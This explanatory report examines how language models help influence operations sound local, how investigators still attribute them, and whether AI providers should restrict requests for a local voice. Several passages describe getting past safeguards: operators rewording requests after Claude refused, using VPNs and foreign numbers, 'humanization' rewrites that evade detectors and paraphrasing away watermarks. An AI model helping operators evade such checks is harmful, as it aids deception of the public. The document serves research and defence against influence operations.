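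Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could imitate individual people's emails, text messages and tweets. For each kind of text, they had it rewrite one person's writing in the style of many other people, so that every imitation had the same content and could match its target only in style. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, most firmly for tweets and least firmly for emails. More elaborate instructions, including a procedure in which GPT-4o drafted several plans and voted on them, did not consistently improve the imitations.

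Some of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than real texts by the wrong person. Zeng and Nini think this is because GPT-4o varied its vocabulary too much. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, so a text that hardly repeats anything looks unlike any individual's writing.

The newest test, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, November 2026), used six models that were available in December 2025 and January 2026. Gupta and Ishihara gave the models three Amazon reviews by the same person and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, who should be easiest to imitate. An imitation succeeded if a program rated it similar enough to the real reviews to be by the same author.

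| Model | Imitations that passed as the target author |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro did so well largely because it copied. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the examples exactly, and 690 even when the instructions forbade copying. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches when they compared the reviewers' own texts with one another. Copying may fool a verification program, but anyone who has the original reviews can find the repeated sentences with a search.

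Most operators don't need to pass such a strict test. An invented nurse has no earlier writing for a program to compare with her posts, so they only have to sound like a nurse could have written them.

### Imitating social media users

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested something closer to what operators do in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). They had nine open-weight models imitate particular users in one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these replies from real ones, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

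At first, the models received a description of the user's interests and way of writing. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time, whichever model had written the replies. The researchers then tried several improvements:

- Adding ten of the user's real replies as examples lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Adding relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
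- Fine-tuning the model on real replies had mixed effects, and made some models easier to detect.
- Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human to a second classifier typically lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points.

Pagan and colleagues report that even with the best combinations, the classifier's accuracy was 70–80%, well above 50%. Replies on X were the hardest to detect.

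Describing the user to the model made no difference for most models, and sometimes made the replies slightly easier to detect. Operators often rely on such descriptions, as the Chinese users behind the data centre campaign did. Their comments might have been more convincing if they had given the model real comments to copy.

The features that made the models' text detectable changed as the instructions improved. On X, the number of hashtags and emoji was an important clue at first, but it mattered much less once the models were given examples. Average word length then became the most useful clue on all three sites. Hostility remained an important clue on X and Reddit, perhaps because developers train chatbots to be polite. Consistent with that explanation, models without the extra training that turns them into assistants were generally harder to detect.

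The classifier was trained on replies by the same model it had to detect, an advantage investigators usually lack. But it classified one sentence at a time, while an account normally has many posts to examine. Eight of the nine models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The exception, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, was no better at passing for human than its smaller counterpart, but a test of these models is weak evidence about the best commercial ones.

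Software also detects text written by models better than people do. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which human judges accepted model-written conversations as real. A persona that a classifier would catch could therefore still convince ordinary readers.

### Dialect and local knowledge

A person's dialect can show that they belong to a community, and outsiders can easily get the dialect's rules wrong. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. Speakers of the dialect are likely to notice if an outsider uses "be" as a general replacement for "is". Influence operators have reason to attempt the dialect, since several past operations involved posing as Black Americans.

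Models that imitate a dialect can use too little of it or too much. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) deals mainly with models that are given the start of a post in the dialect and continue it in textbook English. Its instructions to human judges also describe text that piles up dialect features as no real speaker would, uses them incorrectly or reads like mockery. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found that models favor standard English and, when they do attempt the dialect, make grammatical mistakes and produce stereotypes.

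Judges from the community have been less critical. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated human and model-written texts on several scales, including coherence, the number of dialect features and whether the writer sounded Black. The models' texts scored about as well as the human ones on many of the linguistic measures. So a model can produce a version of the dialect that its speakers find plausible, at least in short passages.

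The two sets of findings are compatible. A judge who reads one short text may accept three dialect features in a row, but someone who follows an account for a month might notice the same three in every post. People rating short passages can't detect that kind of exaggeration, which is the kind an operator is most likely to produce by asking a model for comments in bulk.

Local knowledge is harder to assess, because none of these imitation experiments checked whether the models' local details were correct. GPT-4 evidently associated hook turns with Melbourne in 2023. To pass for a resident, it would also have to identify which junctions have them and mention them about as often as residents do. A model that uses the best-known fact about a place will produce a stereotype. An Italian might find remarks like the one about espresso clichéd, even though they misled a Llama model.

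The social media experiment offers some indirect evidence. The models became harder to detect when they were given relevant earlier posts, so part of the problem was missing context rather than poor style. Operators can supply that context, as the data centre campaign did with a regional newspaper's report. But an operator who has never lived in Ohio can't easily tell whether the details a model adds are right.

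### Whether newer models give less away

A missing "the" was a hint of the writer's first language. An overly varied vocabulary or an unusually polite tone suggests only that a model wrote the text, and many honest people use models too. Overdone dialect and wrong local details are better evidence of a false persona because they conflict with the account's claimed identity, but researchers have measured them much less.

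People seem to find newer models' writing harder to recognise. In experiments with more than 3,800 human judges, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's were. However, GPT-5 was also better than GPT-4 at telling machine answers from human ones. Better models may therefore help both operators trying to fool readers and investigators who use models to check suspicious text.

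Software could still recognise the models of early 2026 by their vocabulary. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify each review's writer as a person or one of the six models, using only counts of words and word pairs. It was right 87% of the time and recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Gemini 3 Pro was the hardest model to identify. The classifier labelled less than 74% of its reviews correctly and most often mistook the rest for human writing.

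Some of that accuracy may come from typography. The classifier's most useful words included "I've", "it's" and "don't", each listed twice, most likely because it counted the versions with straight and curly apostrophes separately. An operator could remove that clue with a single find-and-replace. Other differences were real preferences in word choice. People's use of "great" set them apart from most of the models, and "Compared" was the best clue for identifying Grok.

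How operators use a model may matter more than which model they use. A model prompted with a few examples keeps many of its own writing habits, but fine-tuning it on a large amount of an author's work can change them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one author's books. The study suggests that experts recognised prompted writing by its clichés, overblown prose and lack of subtext, and that fine-tuning removed many of these signs.

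*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared models with trained human writers. When the model had only been prompted, experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time, while ordinary readers preferred it 44.0% of the time. After fine-tuning, the experts largely lost the advantage their training gave them, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

An operator could similarly fine-tune an open-weight model on thousands of posts from a local forum, without any provider seeing it. Pagan and colleagues had mixed results with fine-tuning, which suggests that this is harder with small models and one-sentence replies than with GPT-4o and whole books.

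## What outside investigators can still use

Outside researchers can't see an operator's instructions to a chatbot or the internet address they came from. But an operation still has to publish its text somewhere, at a particular time and under someone's name, and any of these can expose it. Recent investigations relied on such evidence much more than on the quality of the writing.

### Authors who do not exist

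Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026) maps Russian efforts to plant articles in real African news outlets between 2021 and 2026. Working with Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation, Graphika identified 35 "ghost reporters", bylines that don't belong to real journalists. It also found nine fake experts, who supplied quotations instead of writing long articles. Real journalists sometimes quoted them.

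Investigators can expose fake analysts by checking their biographies. An analyst who used the surname Dongobada began appearing in African media in February 2021. Al Jazeera found no record of his education or employment, according to ADF Magazine (2025). His photographs showed Jean Claude Sendeoli, a Central African teacher and football referee who had died in 2020.

The missing records are weak evidence, because many real freelancers leave little trace online. The photographs of the dead man are much stronger evidence. An operator could have avoided the match by generating a face. A disinformation researcher quoted in Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* was surprised that this operator had not done so.

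Investigators can still check the biography of a persona with a generated face. In a commercial case described by PPC Land, the trade publication Press Gazette checked the claims of a finance writer whose existence it could not verify. Deloitte had no record of employing her, and neither did the Auckland rugby club where she said she had coached. A language model can easily add such details to a persona, but each one is another claim that investigators can check with an outside source.

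Graphika was highly confident that 38 of the 44 personas it examined were fabricated and moderately confident about the other six. Those six shared names with real experts, whom Graphika could not connect to the articles. In each case, an operator may have stolen the expert's identity, or the expert may have written the article and never promoted it.

One invented author can lead investigators to others. ChatGPT helped write the articles of "Dr Manuel Godsin", the supposed Bergen scholar, which appeared on 27 websites. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard said some of those sites had also published João Fabunmi, another invented author. Vanguard removed articles by both after Code for Africa contacted it. Graphika followed such connections on a larger scale and used text-based detection to find new names. It found 658 articles and posts on 138 websites and 113 Facebook accounts, with clusters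 around 15 authors and 24 websites. Real freelancers write for some of the same outlets, so sharing an outlet with an invented author is only a reason to check a writer.

These investigations relied partly on the technology companies. Meta supported Graphika's work. ADF Magazine reports that Meta also found the network behind Godsin and alerted OpenAI before Code for Africa verified the campaign. Outsiders may find it much easier to confirm a case than to discover one.

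A false biography also doesn't show who invented it. Some of the evidence for Russian involvement was financial. AUBG's *Africa's Ghost Reporters* describes middlemen who worked for Russia and paid media in Togo and Burkina Faso to publish articles. Forbidden Stories obtained leaked documents about a Russian network that worked against American and French influence in Africa. The documents included a budget of nearly $7.3 million for ten months of 2024 and an internal report on where articles had appeared. Rewriting the articles would not have changed these records.

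### Copied text and forgotten instructions

Searching for an exact phrase is an easy way to connect accounts or websites, but a language model can defeat it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem at DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists.

Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced mentions of the original outlet with its own name. On 20 September, it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Searches for phrases from the rewritten articles found no matches.

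Wack and colleagues could still match many of the articles to their originals, because the model had reworded the stories but kept the same facts, people and quotations. The articles also appeared on the same day as the originals and used the same images or other media.

Some articles also contained notes from the language model. One identified the text as written by GPT-3, and another explained that the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government". Others scored stories for importance, which suggests that the operators used AI to choose what to rewrite. Such notes can reveal part of an instruction that normally only the provider sees. But they are easy to delete, and honest publishers who use chatbots can also leave them in by accident.

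The rewriting did the operation little harm. After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out other causes. In a survey of 880 Americans, readers found articles about Ukraine from before and after the change about equally persuasive, and the site equally credible.

Wack and colleagues already knew that DC Weekly belonged to an influence operation when they collected its articles. They therefore showed that an investigator can trace rewritten stories on a known site, which is easier than identifying an unknown site among thousands that summarise the news.

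The same difficulty arises on social media. Operators have often posted one message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls CopyPasta. If a model paraphrases the message for each account, searching for the exact wording will no longer connect the accounts. But identical text can still appear when other sites republish an article. Many African websites republished the ghost reporters' articles, so searching for a sentence from one copy could find the others even if a model had written the original.

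### Working hours and internet blackouts

The Internet Research Agency was active during Moscow office hours, and Polskanews.org, a website that posed as a Polish news outlet, showed a similar pattern. DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026) reports that, from May 2020 to April 2023, the site published mostly on weekdays between 06:00 and 16:00 UTC. Activity started in earnest at 06:00, which is 9 a.m. in both Minsk and Moscow.

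The seasonal shift in posting times is more suspicious than the office hours themselves, which a small Polish outlet might also keep. Poland moves its clocks twice a year but Belarus and Russia do not, so staff in Warsaw would have had to start at 7 a.m. in winter and 8 a.m. in summer to produce this pattern. The pattern disappeared in spring 2023, when the operators introduced software that republished old articles around the clock.

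Internet blackouts provide a better test because operators do not choose when they happen. On 13 June 2025, an X account that claimed to support Scottish independence stopped posting for sixteen days. Dozens of similar accounts stopped at the same time, as Iran cut internet access after Israeli strikes, according to the UK Defence Journal. Iran cut access again in January 2026, and the journal found that the same accounts stopped posting almost simultaneously.

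Real people also stop posting for a fortnight. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of genuine Scottish accounts happened to go silent during each blackout, compared with 90% of accounts run from Iran. Each silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 45, and two independent silences would have a combined ratio of about 2,000. If the starting odds that someone in Iran ran the account were 1 to 99, the two silences would raise the probability to about 95%.

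The calculation works only if the investigator did not choose the account because it went silent. If someone searches for accounts that went quiet in June, every account found will have done so, and only whether they also went quiet in January is a real test. The journal says it was already watching some of the accounts before the first blackout, so both silences are informative for those accounts.

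Other evidence supports the Iranian connection. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What’s Hiding Under the Kilt?*, had already attributed a network of more than 80 such X accounts to Iran. In November 2025, X began showing the country where an account appeared to be based. A BBC investigation then found several pro-independence accounts connecting through X's Android app for Iran, according to The Cipher Brief (2025). Iran International reports that the accounts the UK Defence Journal tracked also had matching creation dates, username changes and posting rhythms.

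X's location labels gave the public a little information that only the company used to have, but they are not always reliable. Fortune (2025) notes that travel and VPNs can make the location misleading. It also found no evidence connecting the newly exposed foreign accounts in American politics to governments. Some of their owners may only want money, since X shares revenue with popular accounts (Axios, *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S.*, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that researchers advise against suspecting an account based on its label alone.

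### Servers, file names and stray letters

The code of four Polskanews.org articles from late 2020 also contained hidden tags that marked the document's language as Russian and the Polish text as an exception. Word processors add such tags to set the language for the spelling checker. DFRLab concluded that someone had written the articles in software set to Russian and pasted them into the site.

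In one article, three words had a Cyrillic "у" in place of the Polish "ó", which looks different but stands for the same sound. The writer had typed "ó" correctly 21 times in the same article, so the mistakes were probably occasional lapses into habit. In another article, the headline began with a Cyrillic "С", which looks identical to the Latin "C". Readers could not see the mistake, but the letter was encoded as "%D1%81" in the article's web address, which appeared in links on 23 archived pages.

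These traces come from the writer's keyboard and software rather than their grammar. Correcting the Polish with a language model would probably replace the stray letters, but it wouldn't rename an image file called "польский-злотый" (Russian for "Polish zloty") or stop a word processor from adding new tags when the writer pasted in the corrected text. Deleting the evidence from the site may not help, because the Internet Archive keeps old copies of web pages, and DFRLab searched 3,278 of them.

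Some of the Cyrillic on the site was in the names of Ukrainian and Belarusian organisations or in embedded social media posts, so DFRLab had to sort the examples by hand or by rule before counting any as a slip. The remaining examples don't prove that the writer was Russian, because Belarusian and Ukrainian keyboards also have the Cyrillic "у", and many people in both countries use Russian software. DFRLab considers Belarusian involvement possible, perhaps in coordination with Russia, but says that definite attribution would require more intelligence.

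Hosting and account details can connect a site to others. Two users with names like "Dfrerg regsdfg" published more than 600 of the site's articles. Its code contained a fingerprint of one user's email address, which DFRLab traced to admin22@admin.com. The same fingerprint on another site would suggest that the same people had set up both, but DFRLab reports no such match. DFRLab also notes that the site's hosting company has a reputation for ignoring complaints. The company's customers share servers, so a shared address is weak evidence of a shared owner.

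### Narratives and local details

An operation's choice of stories can indicate whom it serves. Two days before Poland's 2023 election, Polskanews.org claimed that the ruling party had collected data on people at an opposition march. No other Polish outlet reported the story, but two Belarusian Telegram channels spread it in Russian. Four days after the vote, the site stopped publishing original articles in its opinion and military sections.

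A change of subject can be more revealing than a consistent opinion. When the supposed Scottish accounts returned after the June blackout, they shifted together towards anti-Israel and pro-Iranian posts, according to Cyabra, a company that sells disinformation detection. A genuine supporter of independence might hold those views, but many supporters would be unlikely to change subject on the same day. Support for independence is not itself evidence of a link to Iran. The New Arab's *UK claims pro-independence Scotland X accounts 'went silent' amid Iran net blackout* (2026) stresses that the movement is popular and not connected to the Iranian government.

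Mistakes about local details have helped less in recent cases. According to The Jerusalem Post, accounts linked to the Iranian network claimed in January 2026 that the British Army was sending tanks down Edinburgh's Royal Mile. Anyone in the city centre could see that this was false, but it was a deliberate invention rather than an outsider's mistake, and a Scottish hoaxer could have posted it too. A small mistake about a bus route or a school holiday would be better evidence that the writer had never lived there, but it takes a reader who has lived there to notice it.

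### What rewriting removes and what others can fake

An investigator also has to consider whether someone planted the evidence to implicate another country. The ratings below are judgements based on these cases, not measurements.

| Signal | Who can see it | Does rewriting remove it? | How easily can someone fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language errors | Anyone who knows both languages | Mostly | Easily, with a model's help |
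| Posting times | Anyone with the posting history | No | Easily, by scheduling posts |
| Silence during a blackout | Anyone with the posting history | No | With difficulty, because it requires reacting at once |
| Country shown by X | Anyone | No | Easily, with a VPN |
| Shared domains, hosting and account details | Anyone who inspects the sites | No | Hosting easily, private account details with difficulty |
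| Language tags and file names | Anyone who inspects the code | No | Easily |
| Reused photographs | Anyone, by image search | No | Easily, by stealing a photograph from the right country |
| False biography | Anyone who can contact employers or schools | No | The deception is real, but the biography can point to the wrong country |
| Identical text | Anyone, by searching | Yes, unless others republish it | Easily, by copying |
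| Same story, day and images | Anyone who finds the original | Seldom | Easily, by using the same sources |
| Chatbot phrases or instructions | Anyone | No, rewriting can add them | Easily, by typing them |
| Narratives that suit a state | Anyone who follows the subject | No | Easily, and sincere supporters share them |
| Wrong local details | People who know the place | Sometimes | Easily |

Most of these signals survive rewriting, and most are easy to fake individually, but faking several consistently over years is harder. To frame Russian speakers for Polskanews.org, someone would have had to leave stray letters in 2020 that nobody publicly reported until 2026, and keep Minsk hours through every change of season. Investigators should therefore look for signals that an operator would have to fake separately, unlike a Russian language tag and a Russian file name, which may both come from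 the same borrowed laptop.

### AI-text detectors

Many AI-text detectors, including GPTZero, rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is to a language model. Models tend to produce predictable wording, but so do people with a limited vocabulary.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these human-written essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

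Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share that the detectors flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays "as if written by a non-native speaker", the share of those flagged rose to 57%. An investigator using these detectors would therefore have been more likely to flag an honest immigrant than an operator who had asked ChatGPT to sound native.

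The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019. The best commercial detectors have since become much more accurate. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words each, by well-known writers and published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

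Neither result measures bias against non-native speakers. By its own figures, Pangram wrongly flags 0.032% of texts by people writing English as a second language, compared with 0.01% of texts in general. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, another detection company, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which include nearly every social media post.

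Free detectors are still risky to rely on. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022, and the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing by native speakers made some detectors more likely to flag the text and others less likely, even though the authors and content were the same. The study used the detectors' standard settings, so adjusting the thresholds might have made some of the worst ones usable. An investigator who hasn't tested a detector on similar text can't know what its flags mean.

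Even an accurate detector may miss an operator who takes some care. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by one author and asked them to write in that style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, though they had caught nearly all the text written from simple instructions. Detectors also do worse in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram caught 71% of the machine-written non-English texts it was tested on.

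Detectors may also correctly flag AI use by honest writers, such as people who have a chatbot correct their writing in a second language. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of AI-labelled rewrites escaped both detectors after "humanization", a further rewrite meant to make them look human.

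The use of a model also does not distinguish a fake news site from a real one, since *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that real newspapers use models too. According to CyberScoop, Recorded Future's analysts did not even treat high detector scores as proof that a model had written articles from the Russian operation Doppelganger.

### Watermarks

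Liang and colleagues recommended watermarks as one alternative to measuring perplexity. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds as its model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured groups.

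In text without the watermark, about half the tokens should come from the groups the watermark favours. If 140 of 200 tokens do, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is roughly one in a hundred million. For the same proportion in a shorter text, 21 of 30 tokens, the probability is about 2%. A watermark can therefore identify a long article much more reliably than a single comment. Testing for a watermark also doesn't penalise people for writing simple English.

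An operator can avoid a watermark by using an open-weight model without one, or weaken it by having such a model paraphrase the text. Outsiders need the provider's key or a public checking tool to detect a watermark. Even an error-free check shows only which company's model produced the text. Dark Clark's operators and a Peruvian student could both have used ChatGPT, and an ordinary watermark would be the same in both their texts.

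### Forged Russian errors

A model that can remove Russian errors from English can also add them. *RILEC* includes thousands of synthetic errors to provide more examples for training software that finds such errors for learners and teachers.

They produced the errors in several ways. They replaced correct words with mistakes that Russian students had made in essays, and English nouns with Russian ones written in Latin letters. They also trained a small language model with a reward for each sentence that contained the right kind of error. This worked for three of the five kinds, but the model produced gibberish instead of imitations of Russian words.

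The easiest method was to ask a chatbot. In July 2024, the researchers gave three models real sentences with Russian-influenced mistakes and asked for new sentences that kept the mistakes. An expert judged 38 of Claude 2's 40 attempts successful. Mistral succeeded about half the time, and GPT-3.5 never did. All three models are now old, and the person prompting them didn't need to know Russian.

An apparent Russian error now proves less, but this is an inference from this work. *RILEC* studied students, not influence operations, though it warns that others could misuse such methods to simulate the influence of a first language. People could already fake errors before language models, and DFRLab warned in 2018 that anyone could leave out articles. But an impostor who knew only that rule would probably not have written that a train "overcame" a distance, whereas a model can supply many kinds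 of error in any number of posts.

How much forged errors weaken the evidence depends on how common they are, which nobody has measured. Suppose 40% of Russian operations leave a consistent pattern of Russian errors, compared with 1% of other foreign operations, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40. If one in ten of the other operations starts to forge the pattern, about 11% of them will show it, and the ratio will fall below 4.

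Faked language errors hinder attribution more than detection. If a supposed nurse from Ohio makes errors typical of Russian speakers, the account is suspicious even if the errors are faked, but investigators can no longer tell as easily which country is responsible.

Software is unlikely to settle whether a Russian-influenced error is genuine. The best classifier trained on *RILEC* had an average F1 score of 74% across the five kinds of error, but only 33% for expressions copied word for word from Russian. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude often labelled errors as Russian-influenced when they were not. None of these tests involved telling a real learner's errors from a machine's. The date of a post is still a better guide, since a forger before 2022 would have needed to know how Russian speakers write English.

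## Whether developers should treat requests for a local voice as a misuse risk

The company that runs a chatbot sees requests for a local voice, and could refuse them or investigate the people who make them. Outside investigators can spot a fake local only after the posts are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid deceiving people about who is speaking, but they have no rule against imitating a dialect, a native speaker or someone from a particular town. Someone can want to sound local without deceiving anyone.

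### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the campaigning ban applies to messages produced or sent at scale. A candidate may have ChatGPT edit a speech that they will give, but nobody may use it to mass-produce posts for a party, even honest ones. The page also lists fake voter letters, fake comments and other astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support) as prohibited.

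Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, forbids fake personas, accounts and news outlets that mislead people about where a message comes from, "how widely a view is held" or whether they are dealing with a human. It also forbids hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, and building or selling tools for such campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of this was already forbidden, but the rules were scattered across several sections. The new section covers both commercial and political deception.

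Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "impersonating an individual (living or dead)" to deceive. That rule may not cover a fake account run in the name of an invented person, such as a nurse in Ohio, but Google's bans on "other deceptive actions" and on passing off generated text as purely human work probably would. The policy allows exceptions for artistic and educational purposes, among others.

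The Russian users who promoted the Burke Institute broke all three sets of rules by posing as ordinary social media users, not by asking ChatGPT to hide the linguistic signs of Russian. A Russian immigrant who gave the same instruction for a job application would not have broken any of these rules.

The companies differ more over honest political work. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped a blanket ban on political campaign content because the ban had also limited legitimate uses. According to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), the November 2026 policy went further and ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. OpenAI has kept its broad restriction on campaigning.

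### The case for restricting local voices

The argument for restricting these requests starts with the cost of convincing English. An operation once needed skilled staff or hired writers to produce it. Secondary Infektion seems to have employed people who could write in at least seven languages, and Peace Data hired freelancers who later became witnesses against it. Operators who wrote their own English left errors that anyone could notice. A chatbot saves operators the expense of hiring writers and removes the errors that could expose them.

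The provider is also unusually well placed to act because it has both the draft and the instruction, so it can detect an attempt to hide the writer's first language as it happens. Once a model has paraphrased the draft, a classifier can seldom recover that language from a single short text.

A company could restrict requests for a local voice without refusing them, by supplying the text and marking the account for review. It could also limit the restriction to users who, like those in the Burke Institute campaign, ask the model to hide their origin in comments presented as coming from ordinary people.

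OpenAI says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Someone could defend a temporary restriction on local voices in the same way, though no provider defends one.

The cost argument is weaker for state-funded operations. At its advertised rate, all of Peace Data's English articles would have cost about 0.5% of another Russian network's leaked ten-month budget. A chatbot saves more for small commercial operators and for anyone who needs thousands of short comments and replies, which freelancers could not easily supply.

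A narrow rule that blocks only requests to hide signs of Russian is also easy to get around. An operator can leave out that instruction and ask for a comment by a nurse in Ohio, which the model will write in fluent English. To stop that operator, the developer would have to restrict ordinary requests for a local voice, and most of the people affected would be innocent.

### The case for leaving them alone

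If developers flagged requests for a local voice, most flags would fall on honest users, because influence operators are surely a tiny share of the people who make such requests. The same happens with a troll classifier when trolls are rare. A migrant may want a letter to a landlord that doesn't sound foreign, and a student may want to learn how people in Glasgow talk. Translators adapt texts to local usage, and novelists need characters who sound as if they come from a particular place.

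A restriction would also burden non-native speakers more, since native speakers have little need to ask for native-sounding English. Older AI-text detectors were already more likely to flag simple English written by second-language speakers, and a restriction would put the same people under suspicion when they asked for help.

OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to classify people by their personal traits or infer sensitive attributes. That rule doesn't cover OpenAI's own monitoring, but if the company singled out users by first language, it would be doing roughly what it forbids its customers to do.

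A restriction might not stop operators, who can hire writers or download an open-weight model. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

This last argument is weaker than it seems. Open-weight models were available throughout 2026, yet operators in Russia and Iran took the trouble to use VPNs to reach ChatGPT. The Iranian users described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also registered for Claude with foreign phone numbers. They presumably found ChatGPT and Claude better or more convenient, so losing access would hinder them at least somewhat.

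A better objection is that restriction could destroy evidence. The instructions operators give a model have been among the best clues to who they are. If a company refused every request to hide a Russian accent, operators would soon learn to phrase the request differently or move to a model that keeps no records.

### The case for judging the conduct

A provider could instead treat the local voice as neutral and consider how many personas the user is running, whether they are hiding a sponsor, whether the target is political, and how much text they want. Anthropic's rules come closest to this view. The company says its policy focuses on how people use its products.

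Its September 2026 report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 fake accounts on X to comment on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The instructions followed a fixed template, and the operation rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. An investigator could recognise this as deceptive without judging whether any of the articles sounded local.

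A rule aimed at foreigners posing as locals would miss domestic operators who also want a local voice. In one such case, a person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali for rural viewers in the same country. The scripts had to be simple enough for "village people" to understand.

Conduct can be hard to judge from individual requests. When Claude refused requests from the people behind a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, they negotiated milder wording. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score local staff on the political slant of their articles. When Claude objected, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Someone who runs a single persona carefully leaves a provider even less evidence.

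Honest groups can also show several of the warning signs. Suppose a tenants' association asks a chatbot to polish letters from twenty members to their city council. The request is political and involves many voices and a lot of text. It is legitimate because the twenty people exist and hold the views in the letters, but the provider can't easily check that. Concealment is the most important warning sign and usually the hardest to see in the text.

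### Five requests

The table applies each view to five invented requests. Under "Leave the voice alone", the company still acts against fraud, but only when it has evidence of deception other than the voice itself, such as the user's own statements or a report from a social media site.

| Request | Restrict the voice | Leave the voice alone | Judge the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct my English", with a draft email | Allow | Allow | Allow |
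| A migrant plumber in Manchester wants an advertisement that sounds as if a local wrote it | Flag | Allow | Allow |
| A novelist wants a conversation between two nurses in Ohio | Allow if it is clearly fiction | Allow | Allow |
| A user writing in Russian wants one comment on fuel prices by an Ohio nurse, with no sign of Russian | Refuse or flag | Allow | Look at the rest of the account |
| A user wants comments by fifty invented voters from one town | Refuse | Allow unless there is evidence of a plan to deceive | Refuse unless the purpose is clearly honest |

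Everyone allows grammar correction, although influence operators ask for it too, as the Iranian group did for its articles. This is a serious problem for the restrictive view, because in the experiment with learners' essays, open-ended grammar correction alone made the writer's first language much harder to identify. A company that restricted requests to sound local but allowed corrections would therefore still let anyone hide some signs of their first language.

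Restricting requests for a local voice would affect legitimate users. A plumber's advertisement that is written to sound local hides very little, because customers will meet the plumber, but software that looks for such requests would still flag it. A company could make an exception for novelists, but it would have to take the user's word that the text is fiction, and an influence operator could also claim to be writing a novel.

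The comment by the nurse is the hardest case. It could be a line for a play, an exercise for a language class or the first post of a fake account. One comment on fuel prices does little harm, so the company can wait without much risk. It can leave the account alone if the user's earlier requests were for translated recipes. If the user asked the day before for comments by a retired teacher in Michigan and a trucker in Pennsylvania, all with the same opinion, the company has good reason to investigate. The instruction to hide traces of Russian is further evidence, though it would be a poor reason to refuse.

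The case for allowing requests for a local voice looks weakest when a user asks for comments from fifty invented voters. If someone posts the comments as real, they mislead readers about how many people in the town agree, however well each one is written and whether the user is in St. Petersburg or Cleveland. But a researcher might want fifty invented voters to test a questionnaire, and a teacher might want them for a mock election. OpenAI's ban on fake voter letters and Anthropic's ban on misrepresenting how widely a view is held both concern the deception, so they would still allow the teacher's request.

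### Whether better language does more harm

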